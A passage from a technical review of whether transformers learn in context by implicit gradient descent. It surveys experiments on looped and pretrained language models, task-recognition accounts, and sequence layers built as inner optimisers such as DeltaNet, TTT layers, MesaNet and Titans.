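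Several measurements support this account. The number of past symbols that best explained the network's predictions rose in proportion to the complexity of the new system, as delay embedding theory predicts. The slowest patterns of change implied by the network's predictions also matched those of the true system. Bao and colleagues also found that the error fell in inverse proportion to the context length, as it should for a method that counts transitions. But the error of least squares falls at about the same rate, so this last result doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

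A network that counts transitions can reach the optimum of a sensible objective without being an inner optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because their definition requires search. The observed frequencies are the transition probabilities that make the context most likely, and the network finds them without comparing candidates or improving a provisional answer.

### Repeating the same layer

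A network that approaches its prediction by repeating one calculation shouldn't need separate weights for every layer. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer applies the same block several times in each forward pass. Researchers can change the number of loops after training, which makes iterative optimisation easier to test.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Forecasting*, trained a single looped layer of linear attention on linear systems with eight variables. In the paper's derivation, p holds the current prediction for each next item, and each loop makes the update

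pₜ ← pₜ + η Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)(sᵢ · sₜ)

This is a gradient step on the same least-squares problem, written in terms of predictions instead of Φ. Every item in the context can contribute to every prediction here, so all the predictions and their errors come from the same estimate of W. In the toy sequence, two loops with η = 0.04 move the final prediction from 0 to 0.4 and then to 0.48.

The designers supplied the loop and a short convolution, a filter over neighbouring tokens that can perform token binding. They initialised the layer as plain self-attention on the context and trained it to predict one step ahead. The layer learned this update rule, including the right filter. The rule was therefore partly designed and partly learned, as with the unrolled sparse coder. With more loops, the layer recovered the system's frequencies and decay rates more accurately, and its long forecasts converged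 to the true path.

The same idea extends to nonlinear systems if a trained encoder first turns the data into suitable features. On a chaotic oscillator outside the training range, a network with one loop predicted motion around only one of the true system's two centres, while a network with 32 loops predicted motion around both. A version that solved the least-squares problem exactly did even better. Lai and colleagues also built models in which an ordinary optimiser updates fast weights on the context. One of these had only 17 trained parameters, and the researchers could use its fast weights to read off the ratio of flow to diffusion in an unfamiliar fluid. They warn that looped models can take more compute to train and run than models of fixed depth.

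In language models, repeated computation seems to favour retrieval. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, including von Oswald, 2026) compared ordinary transformers of up to 3 billion weights with looped and depth-grown ones. A depth-grown model starts shallow and copies blocks of its own layers during training, and the copies then develop separately. An earlier paper, *From Growing to Looping* (2026), found that looped and depth-grown models both develop patterns that recur every four layers, the size of the repeated or copied block.

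At 3 billion weights, the looped and grown models gained more from additional context than the ordinary model did. The looped model, which had 28 distinct layers to the ordinary model's 36, still predicted text less accurately overall. On school maths problems, the grown model's lead widened as the prompt included more worked examples, reaching around 7% with eight.

Kapl and colleagues also trained small networks to label handwritten characters. The networks could either use the examples in the context or memorise a fixed label for each character. In-context learning appeared early and then declined as memorisation improved, though it declined less in the looped and grown networks than in an ordinary network of the same depth. This adds to the fixed-W control's result by showing that a learning procedure can fade after it has formed if the data also reward memorising.

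The researchers disabled attention heads that behaved like induction heads to find out what the language models relied on. This harmed the looped and grown models more than the ordinary one, both in learning from examples and in predicting later tokens. Most of the strong induction heads in the grown model came from heads that already behaved this way early in training, before the layers were copied. The experiments did not test for least squares, so some heads may do something closer to it. But on text, the models with iterative depth depended more on matching and copying than the ordinary model did, although iterative depth suits gradient descent well on linear sequences.

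## Whether pretrained language models do this

In the experiments on regression and artificial sequences, every prompt followed a rule the network had never seen, so it had to learn something from the examples. Prompts for language models often rely on facts the model already knows. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Germany:", a model has to work out that the question is about capitals, but it has to get Berlin from its weights, because two examples about other countries couldn't teach it the capital of Germany. Gradient descent could still play a part, for instance by fitting a simple map from the model's representation of a country to its representation of a city, but those representations would already have to contain most of the answer.

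The training also differs, because language models acquire in-context learning only as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) therefore distinguishes what transformers can do from what pretraining makes them do.

### Attention rewritten as fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that pretraining leads language models to learn from examples by gradient descent. They started from linear attention, whose fast weights gain one term with each token. If the prompt consists of worked examples followed by a question, the layer's output for the last token is

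(W₀ + ΔW) q, with ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Here q is the last token's query vector, W₀ collects the terms from the question itself, and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples. As in the regression experiments, a gradient step on a linear layer gives a sum of the same form, with error signals in place of values and training inputs in place of keys. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

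The algebra is correct, but it applies to every linear attention layer, including one with random weights. Suppose an example token has a key of 2 and a value of 3, and the query is 5. Attention adds 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 to the output, as would raising a weight by 3 × 2 = 6. This match holds whether or not the 3 is a prediction error. The values were prediction errors in von Oswald and colleagues' regression construction, but the derivation for language models doesn't require this. It only rewrites the attention formula, so it can't show that a language model reduces any loss. It also leaves out the softmax, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way.

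Their experiments could have supplied the missing evidence. They used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification datasets. For each dataset, they compared the effect of putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with the effect of fine-tuning on the same examples. To make fine-tuning more like prompting, they updated only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt. The table shows averages over the datasets. In the last three rows, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation, with the baseline in brackets.

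| Measure | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers corrected by fine-tuning that the examples also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output (random changes) | 0.186 (0.002) | 0.225 (−0.001) |
| Similarity of attention within the question to the fine-tuned model (to the original model) | 0.442 (0.338) | 0.434 (0.355) |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples (random attention) | 0.193 (0.000) | 0.214 (0.000) |

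Dai and colleagues regard these figures as strong evidence for their view. They also list properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share, but most of these follow from the set-up. The researchers arranged for both methods to use the same examples in the same order and to act through keys and values.

The measured similarities are small. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. The random baseline is also easy to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random change is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given change, and it doesn't improve a model's answers. Two methods that both push a model towards the right label would probably produce changes that resemble each other more than they resemble a random change, even if the methods work very differently.

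The percentages in the first row are less impressive than they look. On SST-2, a set of sentences to label as positive or negative, the smaller model with examples in its prompt correctly labelled 91.8% of the sentences that fine-tuning had corrected. But it correctly labelled 92.7% of all the sentences, so a method with the same accuracy and no connection to fine-tuning would score about as well. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 73.9%, so if examples in a prompt act as fine-tuning, they are far more effective than the fine-tuning in the comparison.

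Dai and colleagues also added a momentum-like term to attention, which raised the average accuracy of a model with 350 million weights from 51.9% to 54.7%. The term makes attention favour recent tokens, which they note was already known to help language models. The gain can therefore be explained without treating attention as gradient descent.

### The same measures on untrained networks

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a flaw in one of the measures. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the original output from the new one. Suppose that the original output z has length 1, and that the two methods add unrelated changes r and r′, each of length √3 and perpendicular to z and to each other. Both new outputs then have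 length 2, and the rescaled differences are

(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2

(z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2

Both differences contain −z, so their cosine similarity is 0.25 even though r and r′ are unrelated. Without the rescaling, the average similarity in the experiment fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues then applied the corrected measure to networks that can't learn in context. One had entirely random weights, and another kept only the trained model's layer normalisation and its embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into activations and back.

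| Similarity of changes in attention output | SST-2 | SST-5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Random weights | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

An untrained network produces these scores without a learned optimiser, so similar scores in a trained model are not evidence of one. A corrected measure of attention patterns gives the original claim slightly more support. On that measure, the trained model averaged 0.22 across the five datasets, compared with 0.15 for the random network and 0.10 for the one with trained embeddings, though it did not score highest on every dataset.

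There is another reason to expect in-context learning and fine-tuning to differ. When a language model reads examples, each layer's activations depend only on the layers below, but in fine-tuning, each layer's gradient passes back through all the layers above. Deutch and colleagues therefore designed a form of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and adjusts only its own weights. For attention outputs, its similarity to in-context learning was 0.167, compared with 0.102 for ordinary fine-tuning. For the corrected measure of attention patterns, the figures were 0.336 and 0.267. These scores are still low, and the researchers could not rule out that the improvement came from the new method's larger updates.

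All of this counts against the idea that examples act on a language model as fine-tuning would. Von Oswald and colleagues had instead proposed gradient descent on a small linear model held in the activations, whose gradient is far simpler. Deutch and colleagues stress that these two uses of "gradient descent" are incompatible, and their measures don't test for a small inner model.

### Comparing the answers

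Shen and colleagues compared outputs instead of activations. They gave LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, between one and eight examples from each of four classification datasets, and separately fine-tuned it for 200 passes over the same examples. One version of the fine-tuning changed the whole model, and others changed only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer, because the 2022 construction places its linear model there. For each test item, they compared the ten tokens that each method made most likely.

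Fine-tuning and in-context learning shared fewer of these tokens than two in-context runs did when given the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed much more data. On AG News, a set of news stories to sort by topic, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues say the 69% is comparable to what in-context learning achieves with far fewer examples. They suggest that a model with examples in its prompt may recognise the task and then use what it learned in training.

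Shen and colleagues also argued from the order of the examples. For instance, a model y = wx might start from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and learn from two examples that both have x = 1, with targets 2 and 4. One gradient step on both gives w = 0.5 × (2 + 4) = 3 in either order. A separate step on each gives w = 2.5 if the example with target 2 comes first, and w = 2 if it comes second. Language models' answers are known to depend on the order of their examples, which rules out a single exact gradient step on all of them. As Deutch and colleagues point out, it doesn't rule out separate steps. Shen and colleagues tested two optimisers whose results depend on order, Adam and a version of gradient descent that takes the examples in turn. Over ten orderings of eight examples, the output probabilities still varied considerably more with in-context learning than with either optimiser.

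Another of their arguments is weak. At LLaMa's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the 2022 construction's key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMa's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But a network could hold the same information in rotated activations, and the equivalent matrices would then have few zeros.

The comparison of outputs is good evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence about whether the model contains an inner optimiser. Fine-tuning for two hundred passes over eight examples tends to overfit, while a few gradient steps inside the network might not, and the researchers could not search every part of LLaMa that might contain a small model.

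### Context as a change of weights

Newer work describes context as a weight change without dropping the softmax. Dherin and colleagues consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for some token without the context, and c the output with it. They define

ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)a = Wc, so the MLP with changed weights and no context produces exactly what the original produces with the context. For example, if W is 3, a is 2 and c is 4, then ΔW is 3 × 2 × 2/4 = 3. The new weight is 6, and 6 × 2 = 3 × 4 = 12. With residual connections, a bias also has to change.

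*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token and every block of a transformer with layer normalisation. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version for a block modelled on Gemma, Google's family of language models.

These results are exact, but they are again rewritings. Innocenti and Achour's general formula works for any two nonzero vectors in place of a and c. Dherin and colleagues say that the hardware never performs the update, and that such an update exists for any prompt and any weights, including untrained ones. The update also varies by token, so in general no single weight change can replace the context exactly.

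When the context grows by one token at a time, the changes form a sequence, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. They concede that this form follows from the algebra. If W moves by any amount G, even as a step in a random walk, one can define a loss that falls steadily in the direction of G, and the move is then a gradient step on that loss.

Their comparison with real training is more informative. They took a transformer trained on linear regression, fine-tuned its MLP on the examples from the prompt, and compared the result with the implicit changes. The two reduced the test loss in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. This is evidence of similar behaviour only in a network trained to solve regression problems. Innocenti and Achour also tested their formula only on regression, and leave language models to later work.

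### Nearest neighbours or gradient descent

If a language model fitted a classifier to its examples by gradient descent, its answers should resemble those of a classifier trained that way. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on six datasets. They compared the models with logistic regression, a linear classifier that represented gradient-based learning, and with k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the most similar examples. All the systems received the same examples, chosen for their similarity to the test item.

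On average the language models agreed slightly more with nearest neighbours, and this agreement was strongest on news stories. With ten examples from AG News, the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours was 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But nearest neighbours was right 88% of the time there and GPT-4o-mini 89%, so they had to give the same answer on at least 77% of the items, whatever their methods. On SST-2, where GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time and nearest neighbours 72%, kappa was only 0.44.

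Agreement tended to be higher on datasets whose examples were more relevant to the test items. The correlation reached 0.80, but across only six datasets. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that the models rely on the examples when these are relevant and otherwise on what they learned in training. This evidence covers only the models' behaviour, and the researchers note that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might match the language models better.

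Some behaviour suggests that language models learn from errors. Narnoli and Surdeanu cite work by Zhou and colleagues (2025) in which rare examples had more influence on language models than likely ones, as they do on people. Gradient descent would have this effect, because larger errors produce larger steps. But a Bayesian estimate also changes more when the evidence is surprising, so the effect is consistent with either.

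### Recognising the task

On the Bayesian account, which Shen and colleagues attribute to Xie and colleagues (2021), a language model learns many possible tasks during pretraining and uses the examples in a prompt to infer which one applies. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to be about capitals or largest cities. The example "France: Paris" fits both tasks, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged, but "Turkey: Ankara" fits only capitals. If the capitals task would produce "Ankara" 95% of the time and the largest-cities task 5% of the time, this example raises the probability of capitals from 50% to 95%. The model can then use facts from its training to answer "Canberra" for Australia instead of "Sydney".

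This explains why a handful of examples can be enough, and why a language model may need far fewer than fine-tuning does. Like its counterpart for regression, the account describes behaviour, not mechanism. Task vectors are one proposal for where a model might store the task it has inferred. According to Deutch et al., Hendel et al. (2023) and Todd et al. (2023) proposed that a model compresses its examples into a vector of activations that steers it to perform the task.

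Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, searched for a compact representation of this kind in Llama-3-8B. Each prompt gave 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and then a new query. The researchers corrupted prompts so that the examples no longer followed a consistent relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. The model's accuracy was 66.0% with clean prompts and 40.0% with corrupted ones.

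The researchers then copied activations from a clean run into a corrupted run on the same query, at layer 30. Copying all 4,096 numbers for the query token raised accuracy to 65.5%. Copying only the part along 73 directions, chosen because they varied with the target outputs, raised it to 60.5%. Copying everything except that part left accuracy at 40.0%.

Tang and colleagues also copied activations from a prompt about a different relation into the model along the chosen directions. The model then followed the new relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the same number of random directions and 3.3% for directions taken from an unrelated task. The general pattern was the same in Qwen2.5-7B and on a translation task.

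Unlike the gradient descent studies, this experiment locates part of a mechanism inside a pretrained language model, but late in the network. Copying had almost no effect before layer 15, and its effect rose steeply only after layer 21. By layer 30 the model may already have computed its answer. Since the clean and corrupted runs shared a query, the 73 directions could carry the answer as well as the task. The experiment also doesn't show how earlier layers got from the examples to these activations. Gradient steps, Bayesian inference or a simple lookup could all produce them. Tang and colleagues say they have not recovered the full circuit.

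### More than one method

A single architecture can learn in context in several ways. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the calculation in small two-layer transformers, each trained on sequences from a fixed collection of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the current state alone sets the probabilities of the next one.

With few chains in the collection, the network learned to recognise which chain a sequence came from and used transition probabilities stored in its weights. With many chains, it used an induction head to estimate which state usually followed the current one. For collections of intermediate size, the network first learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence and later switched to recognising the chain.

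The researchers located the circuit behind each method in toy networks by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The recognition circuit contains something like a task vector, because it pools the sequence into a summary of the chain that changes how later layers respond. Neither method needs gradient steps. Language models may well combine methods in a similar way, using recognition for a prompt about capitals and something closer to counting for a newly invented pattern.

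### How far the evidence goes

None of these experiments found a pretrained language model that computes errors on its examples and uses them to improve an inner model step by step, but they don't rule it out. Some layers might take such steps, most plausibly on tasks that pretraining did not cover, where the model can't rely on recognising the task. The tests on language models mostly used familiar kinds of classification and factual relations, so they are poorly suited to finding such an optimiser. Researchers also examined or altered activations only in models with at most about 8 billion weights, so applying the results to the largest current models is an extrapolation.

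The evidence for recognition and matching is stronger because it includes interventions. Tang and colleagues redirected a model's answers by changing a small part of its activations. When Kapl and colleagues disabled heads that behaved like induction heads, language models learned less from the examples in their prompts. At most, the evidence shows that pretrained language models adapt to a prompt through their activations, partly by matching earlier text and partly by forming a compact representation that steers the answer. It is still unknown whether any of them also runs gradient descent on the examples.

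## Layers built to optimise while they read

A transformer trained on suitable sequences can learn to take gradient steps, but engineers can also write the step into a layer's code. A practical reason to do so is that softmax attention keeps a key and a value for every token it has read, so its memory use and compute per token grow with the length of the text. A layer with a fixed number of fast weights uses constant compute per token, but it can't keep everything, and its update rule determines what it loses. Many recent designs use an optimisation step as that rule.

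### Fast weight programmers and the delta rule

The idea is older than transformers. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace it to the fast weight programmers that Schmidhuber described in 1991. In these, a slow network produces two lists of numbers for each input, now called the value and the key, and adds their product to the weights of a fast network:

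W ← W + vkᵀ

Apart from details such as normalisation, this is linear self-attention. The original proposal was more general, because the fast network could have any architecture. In *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Irie, Schlag and colleagues used this freedom to add recurrent connections, and their agents did much better than an LSTM on several Atari games.

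Pure addition makes it hard to correct what the memory already holds. Suppose that the memory is a single number, and a token stores the value 3 under the key 1. If a later token stores 5 under the same key, the memory will return 8, which is neither the old value nor the new one. Schlag and his co-authors therefore used the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

W ← W + β (v − Wk) kᵀ

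The layer first looks up Wk, the value its memory returns for the key k. It then writes the difference between the new value and Wk, multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1 that the slow network computes from each token. If the memory returns 3 and the new value is 5, the difference is 2, so the update gives 5 when β = 1 and 4 when β = 0.5.

This is a gradient step. The loss is half the squared error between the stored value and its prediction from the key,

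ℓ(W) = ½ ‖v − Wk‖²

and its gradient is −(v − Wk)kᵀ, so β is the learning rate. The layer, now usually called DeltaNet, takes one such step for every token it reads.

Schlag and colleagues tested the delta rule on sequences of 40 pairs with only 20 different keys, where the correct answer was always the latest value for a key. The additive rule failed, and the delta rule did better than every alternative they tried. On Wikipedia articles, language models with 90 million weights had a test perplexity of 33.0 with the additive rule, 31.5 with the delta rule and 29.6 with softmax attention. When the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next without a reset, perplexity rose above 260 with the additive rule but was 29.4 with the delta rule. Transformer-XL, which keeps activations from earlier text, reached 25.5 but used about 48 times as much memory. With the same amount of memory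 as the delta-rule model, its perplexity was 65.5.

*Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the additive rule is also a gradient step, but on the loss −v · (Wk). Without a penalty on large weights, this loss has no minimum, because W can always grow further in the direction that lowers it. The delta rule's loss is a more meaningful objective because it reaches zero when the prediction is right, and the update then stops.

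### Which value belongs to which key

DeltaNet stores each token's value under that token's own key. Zhang and colleagues point out that its inner objective therefore differs from predicting the next item. If keys and values copy the items in the earlier sequence 4, 2, 1, the pairs are (4, 4), (2, 2) and (1, 1). A memory of W = 1 fits these pairs perfectly, so it predicts that 1 will follow 1. If each value goes with the previous key instead, the best memory is W = 0.5, which correctly predicts 0.5.

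Real layers are less limited than this, because training sets the key and value matrices. Earlier layers can also copy the previous item into the current token, as they did in the transformers trained on artificial sequences. Zhang's team built several layers that use the shifted pairing. Their language models were competitive with existing ones, and the layers improved addition on numbers longer than those seen in training.

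The team also divided the step size by the squared length of the key (plus any penalty on large weights), which guarantees that a step doesn't raise the loss on the pair just read. The guarantee doesn't cover earlier pairs. Suppose the memory is a list of two numbers, both starting at zero, and β = 1. Storing the value 1 under the key (1, 0) changes the memory to (1, 0). The next pair has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 0. The memory returns 0.6 for this key, and correcting the error changes it to (0.64, −0.48). The second key now returns 0, but the first returns 0.64 instead of 1.

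### Test-time training layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, went further and let the memory be any machine learning model f, with weights W. They named the result a test-time training (TTT) layer. For each token x, the basic version does the following:

1. Measure the loss ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖².
2. Take a gradient step, W ← W − η∇ℓ(W; x).
3. Output f(θ_Q x; W), using the new weights.

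In TTT-Linear, f is a linear model, and in TTT-MLP it is a two-layer network. Both include layer normalisation and a residual connection to keep the updates stable. W returns to the same starting values at the beginning of every sequence.

The outer loop trains the matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q on next-token prediction, along with the starting values of W, a vector that sets the step size for each token, and the rest of the language model. The designers fixed the squared error, the use of gradient descent and the architecture of f, but the inner objective also depends on the trained matrices, which determine what the memory learns to recall. For example, if a token's activations describe both a person and an address, θ_K could select the person and θ_V the address, and the memory would learn to recall the address from the person.

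Sun's team checked that the inner loop reduces its loss. In the first three layers of a small language model, one step lowered the loss on the current token on average. The updated weights also fitted the tokens better than the starting weights would have, and this advantage grew further into the text.

The experiments also show why it matters where the layer computes each gradient. A TTT layer is exactly equivalent to linear attention if f is linear, W starts at zero and the layer computes every gradient at that starting point. Suppose the pair (1, 3) arrives four times, and each step corrects half of the error. If the layer always measures the error at the starting point, the error is 3 each time, so W moves by 1.5 at every step and ends at 6. If the layer measures the error afresh at each step, W moves to 1.5, 2.25, 2.63 and then 2.81, which is close to the correct value of 3.

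Measuring the error with newly updated weights for every token is slow, because each step has to wait for the one before. Sun and colleagues instead updated the weights used for this measurement once every 16 tokens. In a model with 125 million parameters, this change lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, more than any other addition to linear attention that they tested. Normalisation and the residual connection together lowered it by 1.22, and the learned step size by 0.36. The layer therefore benefits from taking many successive steps, which is better evidence of useful optimisation than the fact that its update can be written as a gradient.

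The team trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, a popular recurrent design. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear did about as well as both. With 8,000, it did better than Mamba. Both TTT versions kept improving throughout texts of 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. TTT-MLP made better use of long texts than TTT-Linear but spent too much time moving its larger state in and out of memory. The team left open whether more powerful inner models would be worth their running time.

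### The mesa-layer

DeltaNet and TTT layers correct their memory a little at a time, mostly in response to recent tokens. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a layer that instead finds the best linear memory for everything it has read. At position t, their mesa-layer minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖² / 2λ

where the sum runs over all tokens so far and training sets λ. This is ridge regression, and its solution is

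Φₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) Rₜ, with Rₜ = (Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

In the example with two overlapping keys, the solution with a negligible penalty is (1, −0.75), which returns both values correctly. The delta rule would need repeated passes over the pairs to reach this solution.

The layer doesn't have to store old tokens or invert a new matrix each time, because the Sherman–Morrison formula gives Rₜ from the previous one:

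Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − (Rₜ₋₁kₜkₜᵀRₜ₋₁) / (1 + kₜᵀRₜ₋₁kₜ)

With λ = 1 and the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the regression example, R starts at 1. The first key reduces it to 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the second to 0.5 − 1/3 = 1/6. The products of keys and values add up to 10, so Φ is 10/6, or about 1.67, the same value that ordinary ridge regression gives.

The formula takes little compute, but it has to process tokens one after another, and modern chips are fast only when they process many at once. It also becomes numerically unstable if the layer gradually forgets old tokens, and this forgetting helps language models.

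### MesaNet

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solved both problems. Their layer keeps two running sums and shrinks them by a forgetting factor γ, which it computes from each token:

Gₜ = γₜGₜ₋₁ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜkₜᵀ

To answer a query q, the layer solves (Hₜ + Λ)u = q for u, where Λ is a penalty, and outputs Gₜu. It uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that usually gets close to the answer in a few dozen steps. The main calculation in each step has the same form as linear attention, so existing software can process many tokens in parallel. With no steps, u equals q, and the layer reduces to linear attention with forgetting.

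At 400 million weights, the original mesa-layer was already ten times slower to train, and its perplexity was about 23% worse because it could not use forgetting. The new version made it possible to train a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens. The team gave every competing model the same surrounding architecture and data, and chose each model's learning rate separately. The table gives average scores (higher is better). The first column covers tasks where seeing more of the text clearly helps, and the last covers puzzles with 100 worked examples in the prompt.

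| Model | Reasoning over longer text | Recall from the text | Unscrambling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Softmax attention to the last 1,024 tokens | 45.7 | 40.8 | 6.7 |
| Softmax attention to all tokens | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet did best among the recurrent models, though sometimes by very little, and it beat the full transformer at unscrambling words. On recall it was more than 10 points behind the transformer, whose softmax attention keeps every key-value pair separately. A better solver can't fully close this gap, because the keys in each head had 128 numbers, and a linear memory of that size can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 128 keys. In the 2021 experiments, an additive memory with 64-number keys began to make errors at about 60 pairs.

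Average perplexity also hides this weakness. MesaNet and the transformer had about the same average, but MesaNet predicted better early in a text and worse later. Its early advantage lasted beyond 512 tokens. A transformer that attended only to the last 1,024 tokens also had competitive perplexity on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Low perplexity on long texts is therefore weak evidence that a model retains information from their beginnings.

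Computing the exact solution with k solver steps takes roughly k times as much arithmetic as linear attention, and the team used 30 steps in training. Training speed was still competitive, and so was the speed of generating text, which depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. After training, the layer can stop as soon as the remaining error is small enough, which reduced the average to about nine steps with no loss in performance. In each layer, one or two heads needed more steps as the text grew longer, and these heads often discarded almost no earlier information.

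von Oswald describes MesaNet as a result of the earlier research on mesa-optimisation. The two differ in where the optimiser comes from, since the transformers of 2023 acquired theirs in training. In MesaNet, as von Oswald and colleagues note, training finds the inner objectives but not the optimiser.

### Titans and the choice of a forgetting rule

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added momentum and forgetting to a memory that can be a deep network. Its weights M change by

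Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = αₜMₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The paper calls the gradient "surprise" because it is large when a token differs from what the memory predicts. The numbers η, θ and α depend on the token. If α stayed at 0.99, old content would fade by half about every 69 tokens.

The researchers wanted momentum because the tokens after a surprising event can matter even if their own gradients are small. In the formula, however, momentum only carries the earlier update forward. Giving later tokens more weight would take a larger θ.

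A complete Titans model combines this memory with attention over a limited window and a set of trained tokens that stay the same for every input. Behrouz and colleagues report that it outperformed recent recurrent models and transformers with the same window, and that it found facts hidden in texts of more than 2 million tokens. However, according to *Titans Revisited* (2025), missing code and unclear design choices made the results difficult to reproduce. The MesaNet team also says that the comparisons used one learning rate for all models, which probably favoured some of them.

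Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, classify sequence layers by their type of memory, inner objective, forgetting rule and optimiser. They find that almost all existing designs use either the inner product or the squared error as their objective. One of their layers, Yaad, instead uses the Huber loss, which limits the influence of tokens with very large errors.

| Layer | Inner objective | Optimiser | Forgetting rule |
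|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Inner product, current token | One gradient step | None |
| DeltaNet | Squared error, current token | One gradient step | None, but new values replace old ones |
| Gated DeltaNet | Squared error, current token | One gradient step | Decay |
| TTT-MLP | Squared error, current token | Gradient steps, 16 tokens at a time | None |
| Titans | Squared error, current token | Gradient steps with momentum | Decay |
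| Yaad | Huber loss, current token | One gradient step | Decay |
| MesaNet | Squared error, all tokens so far | Conjugate gradient | Decay of old errors |

Describing these layers as optimisers is more accurate for some than for others. MesaNet runs a solver on its objective, while linear attention fits this description only because the addition it performs can be rewritten as a gradient step.

### Updates in large chunks

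Updating the memory every 16 tokens still leaves most of a chip idle, often using less than 5% of its capacity. A design called LaCT (large-chunk test-time training) therefore makes one update for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Its language models use the Muon optimiser for these inner-loop updates. Every token in a chunk reads the memory as it was before the chunk began, so LaCT models need ordinary attention over a short window to connect tokens within a chunk.

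LaCT also replaces the momentum settings of individual tokens with their average. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) shows that this averaging isn't necessary. Suppose a chunk has two tokens with updates G₁ and G₂, the momentum factor is 0.5 and nothing decays. The first step adds G₁ and the second adds 0.5G₁ + G₂, so the total is 1.5G₁ + G₂. A program can calculate the factors 1.5 and 1 in advance and apply both updates at once.

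Models of up to 1.3 billion weights that used this method predicted text about as well as earlier designs and retrieved information from it better. They found a hidden passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those they were trained on. The method restores the timing of the updates but not the error correction within a chunk, because it still computes every gradient at the chunk's starting weights.

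When a text or video spans many chunks, the memory can also drift. In *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that reconstruct moving scenes from pictures. After each update, their method pulls the fast weights part of the way back towards a slowly moving average of their past values. The pull is strongest for weights that earlier updates changed most. With four chunks per scene, one version raised a standard measure of image quality from 26.9 to 30.0 decibels, although its training loss was higher. This suggests that unrestricted updates had been overfitting.

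The update rules in these layers can also be used to train ordinary weights. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, started from the match between linear attention and gradient descent on a linear layer, then replaced the additive rule with the rules used in DeltaNet and MesaNet. The resulting optimisers were competitive with Muon.

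### Updates inside an existing model

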